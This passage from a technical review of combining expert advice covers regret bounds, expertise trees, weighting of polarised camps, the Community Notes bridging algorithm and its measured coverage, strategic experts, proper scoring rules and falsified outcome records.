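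The regret is of order √(NT log T), or about 0.09 per round for nine experts over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. This bound does not depend on the gaps between experts, but it assumes that when the estimates move from pessimistic to optimistic, the panel's accuracy rises by no more than the sum of the rises in the experts' accuracies. For panels that violate this assumption, Liu and Etesami give a fallback bound that is about 2^N times larger. With nine experts, the fallback would guarantee nothing until after tens of millions of rounds.

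The fallback may never be needed. If the experts err independently and no weight is negative, an improvement in one expert's accuracy raises the panel's accuracy by that improvement times the probability that the expert's vote is decisive. That probability is at most 1, so the assumption holds. Liu and Etesami found that it held for every panel they tested.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Liu and Etesami write that their guarantees remain valid for correlated experts because the algorithms use only individual accuracies. But algorithms that use only individual accuracies cannot detect that C copies B. The elimination algorithm would still keep all three experts, and its loss of 0.1 per round compared with following A alone would never shrink. Meta-CMAB handles this better because its matrix V records how often the experts' scores coincide, so it would eventually split one doctor's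 weight between B and C.

The committee algorithms also need to know after each round whether each expert was right. Liu and Etesami call this "full bandit feedback", but it gives the learner more information than ordinary bandit feedback. A clinic with three or more drugs would often lack this feedback. If the learner can consult only m of the N experts in each round, the regret bounds grow by a factor of N/m. For a coordinator who hears eight of 32 doctors, that factor is four.

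### Expertise trees

One set of weights may not suit every case. Suppose one doctor is right for 90 percent of children and 40 percent of elderly patients, and another has the reverse record. Half the patients are children, there are two options, and the doctors err independently. Each doctor is right 65 percent of the time overall, and a coordinator who doesn't know the patient's age cannot do better than that by combining their recommendations. A coordinator who knows the age can follow the doctor who is better with that age group and be right 90 percent of the time.

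*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* presents a method that finds such specialities from outcomes. The learner sees a few facts about each case, such as the patient's age and sex. It begins with one model for all cases, for instance a Meta-CMAB learner, and considers splits such as "under 18 or not". For each possible split, it trains a separate model on either side. A split is worthwhile if

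Q(left) × n(left) + Q(right) × n(right) > Q(all) × n(all)

where n is the number of past rounds in each part and Q is the estimated average reward of the model trained on them. The learner makes the split with the largest left-hand side and then looks for further splits within each part.

Estimating Q is difficult because the past outcomes came from the learner's choices rather than the new model's. The method therefore divides each reward by the probability that the learner would choose that arm at the time, as EXP4 does, and multiplies it by the probability that the new model would choose the same arm. If drug X worked when its probability was 0.25 and the new model would choose it with probability 0.75, the round counts as a reward of 3. These estimates are right on average only if the learner had some chance of choosing every arm that the new model might choose. Meta-CMAB (UCB) chooses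 without randomness, so its estimates can be biased.

### When a split pays

Each split leaves each model with fewer rounds to learn from. If regret grows like √T, two models that each see half the rounds have a combined regret of 2 × √(T/2), which is √2 times the regret of a single model, so a needless split can raise regret by up to 41 percent. With 64 equally common kinds of case, regret is eight times as high as with one kind, even if the learner knows the boundaries from the start.

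If a share p of the cases falls on one side, a split pays when the gain per round from having separate weights exceeds

(√p + √(1 − p) − 1) × (average regret of the unsplit model)

For an even split and an average regret of 0.1, splitting is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 0.041. The two specialists offer a gain of 0.25, so the coordinator should split. Smaller differences justify a split later in the series, as the average regret falls. Never splitting is worse in the long run, because a learner who always follows the same doctor loses on every patient outside that doctor's speciality, and regret grows in proportion to T.

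### How well expertise trees work

Expertise trees were tested in simulations of 1,000 rounds with four or 32 experts. Each simulation divided the cases into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions according to two features, and each expert was randomly assigned to be honest or adversarial in each region. The learner also saw irrelevant features. With more than one region, ordinary Meta-CMAB failed to learn, while the trees performed best among the methods that had to find the regions themselves. All methods got worse as the number of regions increased, including one that was given the true boundaries. With 64 regions, there were only about 16 rounds per region.

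This test strongly favours methods that split the cases, because an expert who is honest in some regions and adversarial in others may have no useful average record. Few real doctors are that inconsistent. The results for a single region are more reassuring, because there the full tree did almost as well as plain Meta-CMAB even with many irrelevant features, so it rarely lost much by looking for specialities that did not exist.

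The simulations also included simpler alternatives. One trained a model on the 1 or 10 percent of past cases most similar to the current one, but irrelevant features distorted its measure of similarity. Another used a tree to pick a single expert for each kind of case, so it could not combine advice and learned about only one expert per round. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) similarly chooses one language model for each prompt, using a separate linear model of each candidate's performance.

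The full tree is slow because it re-evaluates its splits as data come in. With 16 regions, ten features and five possible cut-offs per feature, building it requires fitting on the order of 800 models. An incremental version updates about 50 models per round but can't undo a split, so chance patterns in irrelevant features affect it more. For a panel of human doctors, the computing time hardly matters.

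Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) tested the method more realistically in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making* by replaying people's ratings of genuine and altered news headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. In groups of 36, the expertise tree was more accurate than the best member in 45 percent of simulations, compared with 30 percent for Meta-CMAB. The best member of a group that size, identified in hindsight, is a demanding benchmark.

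The gain depends on whether the experts have specialities that match the features. Abels and Lenaerts's comparison of people and language models also used expertise trees to set topic weights. People's accuracy varied considerably with the topic of the headline, so the trees could weight people by speciality. The language models were less diverse, and any weighting helps less when experts make the same mistakes.

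## Panels split into opposing camps

A panel can be polarised in three different ways, and observed rewards can settle the disagreement in only two of them.

### Three kinds of polarisation

Some camps make errors independently of each other. Suppose two schools of doctors forecast how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and each school relies on its own textbook. When one textbook is misleading, every doctor in that school gets the forecast wrong, but the other school is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the same patient. Abels and colleagues analyse this kind of panel.

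Other camps err in opposite directions, so that one school overestimates an effect for the same patients for whom the other underestimates it. The average of their forecasts is then more accurate than if their errors were unrelated. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concludes that a crowd is wisest when its members' judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. This holds for averaging numerical forecasts but not for votes between two options. If one camp is wrong exactly when the other is right, they disagree in every round, so equal weights always produce a tie and the coordinator can only follow the camp with the better record.

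Camps may also want different outcomes. Suppose drug X adds six months of life on average but causes constant nausea, while drug Y adds three months and causes none. Two camps can agree on these effects and still recommend different drugs. Abels and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some advisers may have put a rapid economic recovery first. In the clinic, a learning algorithm will learn to give more weight to the doctors who recommend X if the reward is months of life, and to those who recommend Y if it is months without nausea. Data from more patients won't resolve the dispute, because which camp the algorithm favours depends on the reward the coordinator chose.

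A coordinator can separate disputes about facts from disputes about aims by asking experts for forecasts of each outcome, here survival and nausea, instead of recommendations. If both camps forecast equally well and still prefer different drugs, they disagree about how much each outcome matters. Surveys of recommendations, such as the one that found urologists and radiation oncologists divided over radiotherapy, cannot distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

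### Weights for independent camps

When camps err independently, Abels and colleagues show that the best weights follow from two simple steps. Let two camps receive total weights W₁ and W₂, which add up to 1. Because errors in one camp have no covariance with errors in the other, the general covariance formula reduces to

Error = W₁²a₁ + W₂²a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the expected squared errors of each camp's own combined forecast. The coordinator can therefore make each camp's forecast as good as possible before deciding how to divide the weight between them.

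Within a camp of n equally good experts, the plain average is best. By the earlier formula for equally correlated experts, its error is

a = (v − c)/n + c

where v is each expert's error variance and c the covariance of each pair. The camps then count like independent experts of unequal quality, so each camp's weight is proportional to 1/a, and the combined error is 1/(1/a₁ + 1/a₂). More camps just add more terms to the sum.

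An example panel has ten experts, each with an error variance of 1. Eight belong to one camp and two to the other, and errors have a correlation of 0.9 within each camp and 0 across them. The large camp's average has an error variance of 0.1/8 + 0.9 = 0.9125, and the small camp's has 0.1/2 + 0.9 = 0.95. The best weights are 51 percent for the large camp and 49 percent for the small one, so each expert gets about 6 percent in the large camp and 24.5 percent in the small one.

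| How the coordinator forms the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Follows one expert | 1 |
| Counts all ten equally | 0.62 |
| Balances the two camps | 0.47 |
| Balances them, with a correlation of +0.5 across camps | 0.72 |
| Balances them, with a correlation of −0.5 across camps | 0.22 |
| Averages ten independent experts | 0.10 |

An equal vote of all ten experts gives the large camp 80 percent of the weight, so its shared mistakes dominate. Even the balanced panel is only about as accurate as two independent experts. The coordinator could get most of the balanced panel's benefit by asking one member of each camp and averaging the two answers. This gives an error of 0.50, which is lower than that of the equal vote.

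How far to correct for camp size depends on the correlation inside the camps. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weights for the two camps would be 57 and 43 percent. With no correlation, they would be 80 and 20 percent, the same as in an equal vote.

The correlation across camps matters as much as the weights do. With equal camp weights, half of this correlation is added to the error, which is why the error in the table ranges from 0.22 to 0.72. At a correlation of −0.9, the error would fall to 0.016, far below that of ten independent experts. At +0.5, which could arise if both camps rely on the same faulty laboratory, equal camp weights give an error of 0.72, only slightly better than the equal vote's 0.78.

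### When balancing does harm

The weights in the example came out almost equal because both camps were about equally good. Giving every camp the same weight without checking its accuracy is risky, since one camp may be mistaken. Suppose the two doctors in the small camp follow an outdated theory, and their error variance is 4 instead of 1. Their average has an error of 3.8. Splitting the weight evenly between the camps gives a combined error of 1.18, which is worse than following a single doctor from the large camp. The equal vote has an error of 0.74. It happens to be almost exactly the best weighting here, which gives the large camp 81 percent and the small camp 19 percent.

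A coordinator who has grouped the experts into camps needs less data to learn from outcomes how far to trust each camp, because there are only two weights to learn. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for estimated weights, estimating ten separate weights from 30 rounds raises the expected error 45 percent above the optimum, while estimating two camp weights raises it about 4 percent if the coordinator has identified the camps correctly.

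Balancing the schools is even less useful when the experts give only votes. In the earlier panel, seven doctors always agree with each other and are right 60 percent of the time, while the other three always agree with each other and are right 80 percent of the time. If the two schools err independently, one vote per school, with ties broken by a coin toss, gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. That is better than the majority vote's 60 percent but worse than the 80 percent from following the better school.

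The coordinator could instead act only when both schools agree. They agree on 56 percent of patients and are right about 86 percent of those, so this rule is more reliable but leaves 44 percent of cases undecided. If the small school were right only half the time, however, the schools would be right in 60 percent of the cases where they agreed, no better than the large school alone. If it were right 40 percent of the time, they would be right in only half of those cases.

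### Finding the camps

A coordinator who knows past outcomes can look for camps in the table of error correlations. A simple method starts with every expert alone, repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average correlation between their members, and stops when the remaining correlations are close to zero. After 30 shared rounds, the estimated correlation between two unrelated experts has a standard error of about 0.18. A correlation of 0.9 stands out by then, but detecting one of 0.2 takes hundreds of rounds.

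Grouping methods can also find structure in noise. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) showed this in *Two Fault Lines* with data from Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate fact-checking notes. They fitted a model to 212.9 million ratings that placed every rater and note along two axes, with raters who judge notes alike close together. When they randomly shuffled the ratings from another snapshot of the data, the model still divided the variation evenly between two axes, so a large share for the second axis does not prove that raters are divided along it.

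A better test is whether an axis helps predict ratings the model has not seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third axis lowered the error by less than 0.001, and two axes fitted to shuffled ratings did not lower it at all. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that two axes are real. They interpret one as left against right and the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

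People can disagree along an axis without splitting into camps. Andreou and Sirivianos used a *bimodality coefficient*, which exceeds 0.555 when a distribution has two peaks. On the left–right axis, it was 0.597 among raters with at least 50 ratings, indicating two camps, but only 0.378 across all raters, because the model places people with few ratings near the middle. Short records can therefore hide camps. On the institutional-trust axis, opinions formed a continuous range however active the raters were.

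These methods use ratings, not outcomes, so they show who judges alike but not which camp is right.

### How a camp gains weight by adding members

An equal vote gives a camp more influence as it grows. If the large camp in the ten-expert example grows from 8 members to 98, its share of the vote rises from 80 to 98 percent and the error of the equal vote rises from 0.62 to 0.87. With the best camp weights, the large camp's share rises only from 51.0 to 51.3 percent, and the error stays near 0.46. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that in the extreme case of perfect copies, a large group is no more accurate than a single expert.

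Human camps grow slowly, but anyone who supplies an AI adviser can easily add copies, perhaps with slightly different instructions. Learning algorithms don't fully remove the larger camp's advantage. Hedge gives every adviser the same starting weight, so it would begin with 98 percent of its weight on the large camp. The coordinator can prevent this by giving each camp an equal starting share and dividing it among the members.

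Meta-CMAB has a subtler version of the problem. If m identical experts share a total weight w equally, each has weight w/m, and their squared weights sum to w²/m. The usual ridge penalty on a camp of eight copies is therefore one eighth of the penalty on a single expert with the same total weight. Early in a series, when the penalty matters most, the learner will give the copied opinion more influence than it would if only one expert held it. Replacing the copies with their average removes this advantage.

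Camp weights give a group an incentive to look like two camps, because its influence nearly doubles if the coordinator mistakes it for two. Its members could add private noise to their advice to look independent, but that would also make the advice less accurate.

### The rating model of Community Notes

Community Notes applies a form of camp balancing to a very large panel. Twitter, now X, launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts, and rate each other's notes. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first large crowdsourced moderation scheme of its kind. At first, a note appeared if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful. Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own side, so a large enough camp could get any note it favoured published.

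On 28 February 2022 the platform switched to a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for support from people who usually disagree. According to X, a note appears when enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. The underlying model scores ratings as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts each one as

Rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoints. The prediction rises when both positions are on the same side of zero and falls when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates all the positions from the ratings, without labels for who belongs to which side. The last term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*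 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the threshold for publication as iₙ of at least 0.40.

Total support counts for less than support across camps. Suppose, for example, that a note has 90 raters at position +1 and ten at position −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them.

| Note | Helpful, camp of 90 | Helpful, camp of 10 | Helpful overall | Helpfulness iₙ | Old rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
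| One-sided | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.30 | Shown | Not shown |
| Cross-camp | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | Not shown | Shown |

For the one-sided note, the model must predict 1 for the large camp and 0 for the small one. A helpfulness of 0.30 and a position of 0.50 achieve this, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' mean ratings, minus 0.2. The camps therefore count equally, whatever their sizes, as long as they are equally far from zero.

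If everyone in the camp of 90 has rated a note helpful and nobody else has rated it, the ratings alone do not show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The result then depends on the model's ridge penalties, which Andreou and Sirivianos give as 0.15 for the intercepts (the i terms) and 0.03 for positions. Because a high iₙ incurs a larger penalty, the model attributes most of the support to viewpoint and sets iₙ to only 0.13. Another 90 helpful ratings from the same camp would leave iₙ at 0.13, but five from the other camp would raise it to about 0.79. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains, the model uses viewpoint to explain as much of the variation as it can, so a high iₙ means that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful.

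The current system adds checks and models to this core, such as a requirement that a note's position be within 0.5 of zero. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the basic one-axis model themselves, their estimates of iₙ separated published notes from rejected ones almost perfectly.

The Community Notes algorithm rewards agreement between camps and never checks notes against the facts. A coordinator who observes outcomes can give a mistaken camp less weight, but Community Notes has no outcomes to use, so it weighs the camps evenly. If one camp is wrong about a subject, its members can block correct notes, and a false note that appeals to both camps can be published.

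### What evaluations have found

Bertani and colleagues cite early evidence that Community Notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers, and that people repost a misleading post less once it has a note. In their own study, they compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch to bridging. After the switch, raters' estimated positions were less clearly divided into two groups, even among contributors active in both periods. The network of who approved of whose notes changed from two large clusters to a more fragmented pattern. Negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent, so contributors disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the division between camps less closely.

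The evidence that the notes got better is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The study also has no control group, and the pool of contributors was growing at the time, so something other than the algorithm may have changed their behaviour.

Waiting for agreement means that many notes appear late or not at all. According to earlier research that Bertani and colleagues cite, only about 13 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. The note appears 26 hours after the post on average, whereas half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours.

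Coverage is lowest where the camps are furthest apart. Andreou and Sirivianos found these publication rates:

| Topic of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Artificial intelligence and technology | 21.7% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.85% |

A low rate doesn't prove that the algorithm rejects good notes, because people may write worse notes about elections than about scams. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, reached a similar conclusion from 1.9 million notes and independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm identifies the main political divide and selects notes with support on both sides. Because it requires that support, it under-moderates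 polarising posts, including those about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany.

More direct evidence comes from posts that fact-checkers had already judged false. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 percent of such posts about the November 2026 midterm elections. This figure doesn't separate posts on which raters failed to agree from posts for which nobody had written a good note.

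Other platforms are adopting the approach despite these gaps. Meta's *Community Notes* also requires people who have disagreed in past ratings to agree that a note is helpful. The Straits Times reports that Meta began testing its system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in September 2026 as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, and that Meta's Oversight Board considers it an inadequate replacement.

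### Known weaknesses of the algorithm

X's model has one axis, so it cannot fully represent disagreement along two. If two raters share the same politics but differ in how far they trust health agencies, the model places them at the same point and does not count their agreement on a vaccine note as agreement across a divide. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5 percent of those that also barely divided raters on institutional trust, but 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. These divisive notes had low helpfulness even in the two-axis model, so some may simply be worse notes. If X added a second axis, it would still have to decide how to treat them, since requiring agreement on both axes would make the rule stricter and accepting agreement on either would make it looser.

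The algorithm also needs enough raters on both sides. X publishes 7.8 percent of Greek notes, which receive a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate was 11.7 percent, slightly above the overall average. Greek notes' low publication rate seems to come mainly from a shortage of raters.

After allowing for viewpoint, the model gives every rater equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that this slows agreement and lets careless or strategic raters distort the result. They propose adding a parameter for each rater that measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to quality. This resembles weighting experts by reliability within a camp, except that the model still estimates quality from other people's ratings.

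Contributors' ratings may also be less independent because of how they earn the right to write notes. Bertani and colleagues explain that newcomers must first show that their ratings match the eventual consensus. A newcomer who guesses what others will say adds little new evidence, even if the two camps then appear to agree.

AI systems now write many of the notes, though people's ratings still decide which ones appear. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18.0 percent of those achieved helpful status, more than double the rate for human notes. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), X itself runs the six AI writers that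 dominate the system. If these writers overlook the same false claims, diverse raters cannot make up for it, because they can only choose among notes that someone has written.

Organised groups can also influence the ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes and is highly sensitive to bias among raters. Columbia Journalism Review describes an attempt at manipulation on the live platform, in which the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the owner's posts as unhelpful. The note had gained helpful status about three hours after the post, and lost it about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the case shows why a system that relies on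 raters' past behaviour must also account for dishonest ratings.

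## Experts who are worse than random, dishonest or changing

The methods so far use an expert's record as a guide to the next round. A very poor record can be as good a guide as an excellent one, as long as the expert continues to perform equally poorly. A record misleads when the expert hides their real opinion, when someone falsifies the outcomes, or when the experts or the cases change.

### Using consistently bad advice

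On the small panel, log-odds weights and Meta-CMAB can make D, who is usually wrong, as useful as A by giving D a negative weight. EXP4-IX would only learn to ignore D, because its weights never fall below zero. For such methods, Abels and colleagues add an *inverted copy* of each expert to the panel, which always recommends the opposite of what that expert recommends.

Advice from an expert who is worse than random quickly becomes less useful as the number of arms grows. If there are K arms and the expert is right with probability p, choosing at random among the arms the expert did not pick succeeds with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The table shows this for an expert who is right a fifth as often as random choice.

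| Options | Random action | The expert | Avoiding the expert's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 10.9% |

With ten arms, an expert who is never right would raise the success rate only to 11.1 percent. Many bad experts can help much more if their errors are independent. Suppose 30 experts are always wrong, and each picks evenly among the nine wrong arms. They usually name almost all of those arms, so a coordinator who chooses at random among the arms that nobody recommended is right about 87 percent of the time. If all 30 make the same mistake, the success rate is again 11.1 percent.

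Advice that scores every arm remains useful with any number of options, even when the expert is worse than random. In the simulations of Abels and colleagues, an expert with an error level of 0 reports every arm's true value, one with a level of 0.5 reports pure noise, and one with a level of 1 reports 1 minus the true value. At 0.8, each score is 60 percent reversed truth and 40 percent noise. Subtracting that score from 1 gives 60 percent truth and 40 percent noise, which is as informative as the advice of an expert with an error level of 0.2.

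A linear learner needs a constant term to make use of reversed scores. Suppose the only expert scores each arm at 1 minus its true value, and the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a constant term, the weight that minimises squared error is +0.5, which ranks the arms backwards. Adding the constant lets the learner find the correct formula, 1 minus the score. Including the inverted copy of the scores among the features has the same effect.

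No method can use advice that is unrelated to the outcomes, so an expert who is right exactly as often as random guessing may be less useful than one who is nearly always wrong.

### What inverted copies cost

Adding an inverted copy of each expert doubles the size of the panel. This raises Hedge's regret bound by 22 percent if the panel started with four experts and by 10 percent if it started with 32. If the learner treats each expert as a bandit arm, the regret bound rises by 41 percent.

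Adding inverted copies also makes the learner start worse when the experts are good. With two options, either an expert or its inverted copy is right in every round, but never both, so a randomly chosen member of the enlarged panel is right half the time. If the experts are doctors who are each right 80 percent of the time, the learner starts at 50 percent instead of 80. The coordinator can reduce this loss by giving the copies a small share of the starting weight. With four experts whose copies share 10 percent, the term ln(1/s) in the regret bound rises from 1.39 to only 1.49 for each real expert, but it is 3.69 for each copy.

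Inverted copies of experts can make a learner look better than it is. If the real experts are right 20, 30 and 30 percent of the time, the inverted copy of the worst one is right 80 percent of the time, so a learner that settles on it beats the best real expert by 50 percentage points. But the learner has only found the best member of the enlarged panel, without combining anyone's knowledge. Researchers who use inverted copies should therefore also report the accuracy of the best expert with the copies included.

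Reversing someone's advice helps only while that person remains worse than random. If D has been misreading a scale and corrects the mistake, D's accuracy rises to 80 percent and the reversed advice is right only 20 percent of the time. A saboteur could cause this deliberately by giving bad advice until the coordinator starts to reverse it, then switching to good advice.

### Experts who want influence

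Even competent experts may misreport if they care about how much the coordinator trusts them. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who forecast the probability of an event and want as much weight as possible. Suppose the learner penalises the distance between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. An expert who believes the probability is b then expects the weight to change by the factor

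1 − ηb + ηp(2b − 1)

This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1. An expert who thinks the event has a 49 percent chance reports 0. If a second expert is certain of the event and reports 1, the learner sees a tie, although the experts' beliefs average 74.5 percent.

Penalising the squared distance between an expert's forecast p and the outcome removes the temptation to misreport. If the expert believes the event has probability b, the expected penalty is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p equals b. Rules with this property are called *proper scoring rules*. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a weight update makes honesty an expert's best policy only if it is such a rule. These rules also work against experts who collude to raise their total weight.

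Misreporting can do a lot of damage if the learner really does care about absolute distance. With honest experts, weighted majority loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run, but with selfish ones it can lose four times as much. Suppose one expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and an opponent makes the learner wrong in every round. In each round, the expert who is wrong believed its report was only slightly more than 50 percent likely to be right, so its real loss is about one half. The other expert was certain and loses nothing. Over T rounds the two experts lose about T/2 between them, so the better one loses at most about T/4, while the learner loses T. A suitable proper scoring rule lowers the factor to at most 3.41, or 2.62 if the learner randomises. Under mild technical conditions, no algorithm can bring the average regret to zero for this kind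 of loss.

Experts may care about their share of the weight instead of its absolute size. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that weighted majority can then reward dishonesty even with squared loss. Suppose three experts have equal weights, η is 0.5, two of them report 0 and the third believes 50 percent. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so whatever the third keeps is a larger share of the total. The third expert therefore gains by leaning towards the event, and the best report is about 53 percent. Freeman and colleagues replace the update with

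New share = old share × [1 − η × (expert's loss − weighted average loss)]

The shares always add up to 1, so the learner doesn't need the rescaling that caused the problem. Regret is at most 2√(T ln N), the same as the bound for Hedge, so ensuring honesty doesn't weaken the guarantee. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that such rules work because the new share is a linear function of the expert's loss, so an expert maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss.

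That guarantee covers only experts who think one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method for experts who plan further. Before each choice, the learner draws a random expert for every past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × the expert's loss in that round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. An honest forecast minimises the chance of a point in every later draw, so even experts who plan ahead gain nothing by misreporting.

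The drawback is higher regret, of order √(TN) instead of √(T ln N), apart from a logarithmic factor. With N = 32 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 566 and 186, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. The proof also assumes that experts regard the rounds as unrelated, which would be doubtful during an epidemic.

Forecasts that are too extreme are a warning sign that an expert may be dishonest. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) gives the example of pollsters who exaggerate their beliefs to climb a leaderboard. A coordinator can check whether events that a doctor puts at 95 percent happen that often. If they happen 75 percent of the time, the doctor may be seeking influence or may just be overconfident. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate for influence, but it doesn't remove overconfidence or other motives. Roughgarden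 and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who turn a 5 percent chance of rain into 25 percent because people dislike being surprised by rain.

### Falsified outcomes

Sometimes the experts are honest but the records are wrong. For example, a clinic may list patients as recovered when they got worse and went to another hospital. In *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026) let an opponent change each expert's recorded losses by up to C in total. The learner sees every expert's recorded losses, but its own performance depends on the true ones. In the main version of the problem, one expert never makes a mistake.

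When an opponent can falsify up to C outcomes for each of N experts, no method can keep the loss below the order of C log N. For example, with 32 experts and C equal to 10, a randomly chosen half of the experts fail for ten rounds while the records show everyone succeeding. The records then expose those 16, but half of the other 16 start to fail unseen. The learner cannot tell which half is failing, so it is wrong half the time. After five such phases, only one expert has never failed, and the learner has made 25 mistakes on average, although the opponent has falsified at most ten outcomes for any one expert.

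A coordinator who knows C can achieve this rate by choosing at random among the experts whose recorded loss is still at most C. *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, by Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, presents this rule with a bound of (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, or about 93 mistakes in the example.

Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate η can do much worse, with a loss that grows roughly like C². The opponent first records C false mistakes for the perfect expert, which reduces that expert's weight to e^(−ηC). The other experts then take turns holding most of the weight, and the opponent hides each one's mistakes for up to C rounds. The number of turns before their weights fall to e^(−ηC) is also proportional to C. Setting η to 1/C prevents this, because false records can then reduce the perfect expert's weight only to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its starting value.

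Sima and colleagues solve the problem for a learner who doesn't know C. Any loss recorded for the perfect expert must be false, so C is at least as large as the smallest recorded loss on the panel. The learner uses that loss as its guess for C and sets η to 1 divided by the guess. Whenever the smallest recorded loss reaches twice the guess, the learner updates the guess and restarts with equal weights. This increases the loss by only a factor of log C. The restarts are essential because adjusting η without them can make the loss grow almost as fast as C^1.5. In a simulation, the loss grew like C^1.03 with restarts and like C^1.44 with a standard schedule without them.

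If no expert is perfect and the best one has true loss L, a learner who knows both C and L has a regret bound of order √(C(C + L) ln N) + C ln N. The coordinator can no longer tell from the records alone which losses are false, but can recheck a random sample of outcomes, for instance by telephoning patients. If one sampled record in a hundred is wrong, C is probably around 10 per 1,000 rounds.

### Experts who learn on the job

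An expert's record can also mislead because it depends partly on the learner's own choices. Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017), in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, consider experts who improve with feedback but receive it only when the learner follows them. The most promising expert may begin badly, lose the learner's trust and never get the feedback needed to improve. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the learner with the poor advice that the expert actually gave. Singla and colleagues instead compare the learner with what each expert could have achieved with feedback from every round.

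They prove that no learner can guarantee a vanishing average regret against this benchmark, even if it knows how the experts learn and sees the losses of all the actions. In their example, one expert always chooses the same action and the other uses Hedge to choose between two. In one scenario, the learner does not select the second expert for about a twelfth of the series. That expert does not see the outcomes from this period, so it gives more weight to the wrong action in the last twelfth.

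Their remedy, LearnExp, withholds some feedback from the experts that the learner follows often. When the learner follows an expert it had probability p of choosing, it shows that expert the outcome with probability η/(Np). With four experts and η = 0.2, an expert followed half the time sees one in ten of those outcomes, while an expert followed 5 percent of the time sees all of them. Each expert therefore learns from 5 percent of all rounds, spread evenly over the series. For experts who learn as fast as Hedge, the regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 464 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for experts with nothing to learn.

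A coordinator should suspect this problem if experts improve mainly when they are consulted often. Withholding results from doctors would be hard to defend, but withholding them from AI models is easy when the coordinator controls their feedback. A clinic could also tell all its doctors how every patient did, so that the doctors' experience depends less on whose advice the coordinator followed.

### When the best expert changes

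Experts can also get better or worse regardless of what the learner does. Suppose one doctor is right 90 percent of the time for 500 rounds, then only 30 percent of the time because a new variant of the disease appears. A second doctor has the reverse record. Each is right about 600 times in 1,000 rounds, and so is a learner using Hedge, which therefore has almost no regret to the best expert. Switching doctors when the variant appeared would have given about 900 right answers. Hedge keeps favouring the first doctor after that point because the first doctor is about 300 right answers ahead, and the second needs all 500 remaining rounds to catch up.

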